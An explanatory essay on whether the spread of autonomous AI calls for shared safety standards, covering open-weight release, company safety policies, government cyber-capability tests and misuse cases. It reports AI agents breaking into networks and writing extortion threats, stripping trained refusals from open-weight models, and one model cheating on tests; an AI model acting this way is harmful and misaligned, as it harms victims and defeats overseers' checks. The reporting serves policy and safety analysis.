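# Whether the spread of autonomous AI makes shared safety standards necessary

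## What is spreading and what a shared standard is

An autonomous AI system, or agent, plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A few companies make the most capable agents, but similar ones later reach a much wider public, including people who mean harm and people who take too few precautions. Some researchers, officials and company heads have therefore concluded that developers should have to meet a shared safety standard. Such a standard sets requirements on testing, safeguards and release that bind several developers, by agreement or by law. Others expect more from the companies' own rules, better defences or limits on computing power.

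### What makes a system autonomous

An AI agent receives a goal, divides the work into steps, acts, checks the result and retries whatever failed, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one.

In 2026, Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind the JavaScript toolkit Bun, used AI agents to move the whole program from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, the AI developer that bought Bun in 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the steps. Sumner divided the job among four workspaces, each with 16 copies of Claude running in parallel. In about two days they rewrote 535,496 lines of code, and each change went through two adversarial reviews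 before it entered the project. The result did not compile, so Claude spent roughly another 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors. Sumner designed the process and rearranged it when it ran too slowly, but Claude wrote most of the code.

Researchers often measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a system can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), has had trouble keeping up with their progress. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original measure mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and it now has to build much longer ones. Task length matters for misuse because a system that finishes long jobs unattended can supply labour and skill that an attacker would otherwise have to hire or learn.

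### Open-weight and closed models

An agent is built around a model, which stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Users can access a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access between these two, such as services that let customers adapt a closed model without holding its weights. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", because most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data.

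Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore detect some misuse, close accounts, repair a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, the measures that prevent or detect misuse. This control is far from complete, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate.

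Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses control over the copies people download. It cannot monitor requests to a model running on a user's own machine, or cut off access by closing an account. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which puts off casual users, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere or keep the one they have. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove the refusals that training put in. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions altered in this way. That count measures how easy such models are to find and is weak evidence of how many people misuse them.

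Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open weights come with "no undo button". So the developer decides only once whether to release them, based on the testing it has finished by then. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer of a closed model can still restrict it.

Open weights also have benefits. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries study and adapt systems they could not have built themselves. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open weights also help people defend against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged the work as an attack.

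### Four routes by which capability spreads

Autonomous AI spreads most visibly through open release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag leading closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The Chinese developer Moonshot has since published Kimi K3, which it says trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

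Capability also spreads because training becomes cheaper, even if nobody publishes or leaks anything. As methods improve, a developer who starts later needs less compute (the computing power used to train or run models) to reach the same point. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and methods become three times as efficient each year, a rate that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses in a worked example. Training a model with the same ability would cost about $33 million after two years and less than $4 million after four.

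Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same ability from scratch. It requires access to the stronger model's answers, which paying customers have. A company that sells such a service can look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale, but it still has to give its customers answers.

The last route is theft. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without monitoring or account bans, and would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

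A safety standard can address some of these routes more easily than others. Release rules directly govern the publication of weights, security requirements make theft harder, and checks on customers can slow distillation. Falling training costs are harder to address because rules that bind only today's leading companies don't stop a newcomer from reaching the same ability later. The standard would have to cover newcomers too, or it would only delay the spread.

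### Hostile and careless actors

A hostile actor is a person, group or state that intends to do harm with an AI system. A careless actor intends no harm but takes too few precautions. Either can be a developer or a user. For example, a criminal who rents an agent to break into companies is a hostile user, and an office worker who gives an agent unrestricted access to the firm's bank account is a careless one.

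Careless people can do damage without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. With developers, it is hard to tell whether they were careless or just didn't publish their safety work. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta may have done the assessment privately, but outsiders had no way to know.

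The first company policy on catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023) separates deliberate misuse from destruction caused by a model that acts on its own against its designers' intent. The second can happen without a hostile person, though a careless developer makes it more likely.

Few hostile groups can afford to train a frontier model, so most depend on models that others release, sell or fail to protect. Requirements on developers therefore affect these groups indirectly, by changing which models they can get. The requirements affect careless developers directly, but a hostile state that trains its own models would ignore them.

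### How a shared standard differs from a company's policy

A frontier safety policy is one developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The developer chooses the thresholds, usually runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

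*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared standard as a common minimum and a shared way of measuring. Any company may still hold itself to something stricter. The paper's comparison of cyberattack thresholds illustrates why both parts matter. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would be expected to cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold at all. If an outsider reads that all three companies follow their policies, they learn little about whether the companies are equally careful.

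A shared standard can take many institutional forms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals that the heads of three leading developers published within five weeks of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a US federal agency that can block a release, modeled on the aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules with common testing requirements, aimed at a handful of well-resourced laboratories. These companies already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, and critics fear rules that would entrench them against smaller rivals.

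### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea of a frontier safety policy came from METR, then called ARC Evals, in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year and credited ARC Evals with the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter precautions than the one below, and was loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar rules and that competition would then reward whoever solved safety problems first. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year.

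Governments took up the idea of a shared standard at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below its thresholds.

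The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are explicitly voluntary. Signatories set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text does not provide for a common test, an inspector or a penalty. Signatories have all promised to have a policy, but that falls well short of a shared safety standard.

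Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed by February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the policies, still found 12 developers with policies in September 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the most important publishers of open weights, are not among the 20 signatories.

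The law has begun to give company policies some force. Zhu describes a European Union code of practice that requires signatories to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu also describes a California statute that requires large developers to publish a framework and justify material changes within 30 days. Both still let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

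### The question as three claims

The case for a shared standard depends on three claims:

1. The spread of autonomous AI raises the risk of serious harm.
2. Developers acting separately will not contain that risk.
3. A common standard would contain it better than the alternatives.

Whether spread raises risk depends on how much harm each release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, which is called its marginal risk. A release may add almost nothing if equivalent models are already public, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

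Developers themselves have provided some of the evidence that they cannot contain the risk separately. Until 2026 Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company then turned some of those promises into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it did so because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is a frank account of a collective action problem, but it also excuses the company from promises it had made. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

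People can accept that spread raises risk and still reject a particular remedy. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, acknowledged in an open letter that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Opposing a ban is compatible with supporting common rules on testing, and Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, proposed his standards body in the same month.

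Others may agree that separate company policies will fail but doubt that a common standard would do better. It might not cover the developer whose release matters most, or its burden on smaller firms and researchers might outweigh its benefits. In that case, the same effort might prevent more harm if it went into faster repair of vulnerable software, limits on compute, or trusted access, which gives a powerful capability first or only to verified users such as security teams.

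## Measuring how fast a capability spreads

Researchers measure how fast a capability spreads by giving the same tasks to a new open-weight model and a series of older closed ones. The lag is the number of months between the release of the closed model that the new one matches and the release of the new model. Adding a recent lag to the release date of today's best closed model gives a rough estimate of when an open-weight model will match it.

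A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets, how long it may work and what software it runs in, so comparing models requires one tester to run them all under the same conditions. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have done this for cyber capability, so most of the evidence on lags concerns hacking.

### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested frontier models since 2023, published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

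The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a problem in cryptography. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed roughly one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI found the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens for each.

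The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 before stalling.

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and just under seven months after it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

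The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the leading models on that test. DeepSeek had estimated that V4 was three to six months behind them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

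The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Because the models make different amounts of progress with the same number of tokens, a fairer comparison covers only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task on these, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for V4-Pro. Few criminal groups would find even $85 an obstacle, so open-weight models probably attract them mainly because nobody monitors their use.

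### Why the two tests disagree

A narrow task tests one skill, while an attack on a network requires a model to use many skills in the right order, keep track of what it has found and recover from failures. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If every step had to succeed the first time, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish all 32 steps about 72% of the time, while one that succeeds at 95% would finish about 19% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real models can retry, which reduces this effect.

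AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. It also treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The seven-month figure is therefore less well measured than the four-month figure, but more relevant to autonomous attacks.

Neither figure says anything about biology or loss of control. AISI tested only cyber capability and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

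### What release dates miss

A developer often has a capability well before it releases the model. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy, the level above "High". OpenAI released the model to customers as GPT-6 Astra in September. Counting the lag from September leaves out the weeks or months when only OpenAI had the model.

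Some models go to selected users before anyone else, or never reach the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to vetted security teams in April 2026. Open-weight models can also have separate dates for the announcement and the release of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it.

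The best starting date depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of how long defenders have to prepare should count from the day they could first use the closed model, while an estimate of how quickly competitors reproduce a laboratory's work should count from the day the laboratory had the model, an earlier date that gives a longer lag.

Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean everyone can run it on a laptop. The US government tested GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. But a hostile user can rent such chips, or pay a company that hosts open-weight models.

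### The US assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, finished its own tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the overall lag was six months.

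CAISI combined many benchmarks with a method from exam statistics. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI can therefore compare models from different years on one scale, but this reduces several skills to a single number.

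The individual scores show how much better the leading closed models were by then. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a system. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. A test on which every model scores more than 90% cannot separate them, so the science scores alone make the models look nearly equal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the same problem with the cyber benchmarks that testers first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview.

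CAISI also checked a claim by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could train on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

### Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two models released soon afterwards provide evidence on this.

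Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best US models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

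Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, and succeeded in six of ten runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The lag between their first successes was only three months, but Kimi K3 was still less reliable than Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came closer. In Anthropic's tests, reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), compared with 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4%, whereas GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded at any. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously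 unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of human attention and a day of work by the model. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

Anthropic also weakened the trained refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3 and tested the result. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. Other developers published similar copies within days of the model's launch.

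Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it has a reason to stress the danger because it argues that governments should test such models. But it gains nothing commercially by reporting that a free model almost equals one of its own. Z.ai's figures also support Anthropic's report. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai measured Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at 78%.

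Two independent tests support the finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model. In a September assessment summarised by Kumari, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the US frontier in cyber capability. CAISI included US models available only to vetted users, so the estimate does not come from comparing GLM-5.3 only with weaker public versions.

The security company Irregular ran the other test, with less striking results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. This fits AISI's finding that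 open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on separate tasks.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised some of the software in its tests. In an exercise with flaws planted in public code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Closed models also memorise code, so memorisation does not necessarily distort the lag, but it can make any model look better at finding flaws than it is. Memory helps much less with unpublished flaws, so the browser exploit from Anthropic's tests is stronger evidence of skill than a benchmark score.

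The table sets out the comparisons from which a lag can be worked out.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 32-step network | None; below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
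| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Anthropic, ExploitBench | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

### How falling costs spread a capability

These lags measure how soon a well-funded developer publishes an equivalent model. A small developer that had to train its own would take longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) provides a way to estimate how much longer.

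Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f combines how much computing a dollar buys with how much performance an algorithm gets out of that computing, and both improve over time. As f improves, the same performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same spending also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities as smaller developers gain access to old ones.

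If a model costs C to train today and training becomes k times more efficient each year, an equally good model will cost C/k^t to train after t years. The paper gives older figures that can be used to estimate k. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years, or about 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the two gives a k of about 3.6. The cost of training one image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which implies a similar k of 3.8.

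Anthropic's worked example uses a more recent figure, a threefold yearly gain from better methods alone. For a developer with $10 million to train the same invented $300 million model, the cost has to fall by a factor of 30, so t = ln 30 / ln k. With k = 3, the smaller developer waits 3.1 years. If chips also keep improving at the older rate, k rises to about 4.2 and the wait falls to 2.4 years. By the end of the 3.1 years, a developer that still spends $300 million can train a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start.

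Falling costs therefore cannot explain a four-month lag, because with k = 3, training costs drop by only about 31% in that time. The lag is short mainly because companies such as Z.ai, which investors valued at about $65 billion in July 2026, can afford to follow the leaders closely and then publish their weights. If nobody published or leaked weights, small groups would probably have to wait years for the same capability.

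However, the formula assumes that a developer trains a model from scratch. Adding a skill to an existing model can be much quicker. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint UK and US tests, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 two months later. eWeek reports that the new cyber capabilities emerged during post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Once a strong model's weights are public, other people can also build on it, and their costs may be far below C/k^t.

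### How far the frontier has moved

By the end of 2026, "The Last Ones" was too easy a test to measure the best models. AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and had expected every model released that year to fail on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. A model has to gain administrative control of the part of the network that holds the fictional company's research.

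AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on "The Last Ones" in AISI's July study, failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

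Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the result's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI nevertheless expects that the models can do more than it measured.

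### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

A short lag in time can still mean a large gap in ability, because the best models can improve a lot in a few months when the frontier moves quickly.

According to Help Net Security, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its previous estimate of every eight months. If open-weight models lag by L months and task length doubles every D months, the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 2^(L/D) times as long. With D = 4.7, lags of four and seven months give ratios of 1.8 and 2.8. With D = 8, the ratios are only 1.4 and 1.8. When doubling speeds up, the gap in task length can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same or shrinks a little.

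Progress has also been less smooth than this formula implies. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, and in September OpenAI reported a 100% score for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 completed the easier of AISI's two networks in one of ten runs, and a few months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed the harder one in all 12 runs.

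The gap between closed and open-weight models matters most to people with access to the better models, because it shows how large an advantage they have over attackers who must use open weights. It is a poor measure of how much damage those attackers can do, which depends on their own capabilities and on how well their targets are protected. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Kimi K3 would still have this ability if closed models moved further ahead.

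### Estimating when the next capability arrives

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with similar cyber capability would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the lag at four to six months and expects such models during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

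This forecast is based on a handful of models from a few Chinese developers. The wait could be much longer if those companies stopped publishing their strongest weights. It could also be longer if Astra's methods prove harder to reproduce than those behind Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 matched on ExploitBench after about four months. If Astra's weights were stolen, whoever obtained them would not have to wait.

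## Estimating the harm from hostile and careless users

An open-weight model with the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra may appear in the first months of 2027. The harm it causes will depend on who uses it, what they would have used otherwise, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does to the victim. Testers have measured capability in detail, but there is little evidence on these other factors. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has published accounts of people misusing its closed models.

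### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The subtraction takes out whatever people would have done anyway with existing models, ordinary hacking tools or hired help. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × p × D,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed and D is the average damage from a success.

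The following numbers are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms with the tools they already have, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The annual harm is $1 million. After a new release they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the harm rises to $2.25 million and the marginal risk is $1.25 million a year. Of the 25 additional break-ins, ten come from the extra attempts at the old success rate and 15 from the higher success rate.

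The release may also help defenders. If the firms use the same model to repair their software and the success rate falls to 1.2%, the 1,500 attempts lead to 18 break-ins, which cost $900,000. The marginal risk is then minus $100,000, even though attacks have become more frequent.

Capability tests give some idea of p but very little of N, which may change more. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were often not worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that automation will probably change this. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour and has a 2% chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $1,000, which is less than the $2,000 cost of labour. At the same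 odds, the attack would be profitable on average if an AI could carry it out for $46, the cost per run that AISI calculated for GLM-5.2 on its simulated network.

Analysts who estimate how much harm a model's release adds have to choose a baseline, because nobody can observe the world without the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, warns that comparisons can mislead unless analysts use the same baseline. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows the difficulty. When OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology before releasing it in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added little compared with those rivals, but a lot compared with a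 world in which nobody had published such a model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capability, but also reported, according to Bengio and colleagues, that copies it had deliberately retrained for harmful use stayed below its threshold for high capability.

An estimate also depends on the attacker, because a model may help a novice a great deal and a state laboratory not at all. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify, before they test, the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add the setting in which people use the model and society's ability to absorb the damage. They also argue that developers of open-weight models should act on weaker warning signs, because they cannot restrict a model after release.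 Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this advice comes partly from a company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models.

These methods make an estimate easier to check but do not supply the missing numbers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### How small increases add up

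The small additions that Bengio and colleagues warn of can mount up quickly, even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model adds 10% to the annual harm that its predecessor made possible. After 12 releases, the annual harm is 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times what it was at the start. A rule that permits increases of up to 10% per release would have permitted all 12.

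This happens because each developer compares its model with a rival's latest one, so the baseline moves with each release and each developer can truthfully say it has added little. With several developers releasing models every few months, 12 releases might take only a year or two.

A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, would show the cumulative increase in harm. But it would be unfair to whichever developer came last, because other companies would have caused most of that increase. Someone would have to track the total across developers and decide how much each may add, which a single company can't do for its competitors.

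### Two campaigns that used Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort its owners. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more.

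Claude did much of the extortion itself. It broke into networks, chose which data to take, examined victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the threats. The criminal supplied standing instructions and preferred methods. Seventeen demands would total about $1.3 million at the bottom of the range and $8.5 million at the top. These totals are a poor measure of what victims paid, and they leave out the cost of recovery and of exposed medical records.

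The second campaign was espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

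Anthropic estimated that AI performed 80–90% of the cyber espionage campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security specialists were sceptical of that figure. Only Anthropic could see the full record of the attackers' sessions, and a high figure could also help it promote its product.

Even an accurate figure would measure how much of the work Claude did, not how much risk it added. A state with its own hackers could probably have run a similar campaign without Claude, though more slowly or against fewer targets. A lone criminal has no such staff, so Claude may have added more harm in the extortion case, even though the spies had more resources and chose more important targets.

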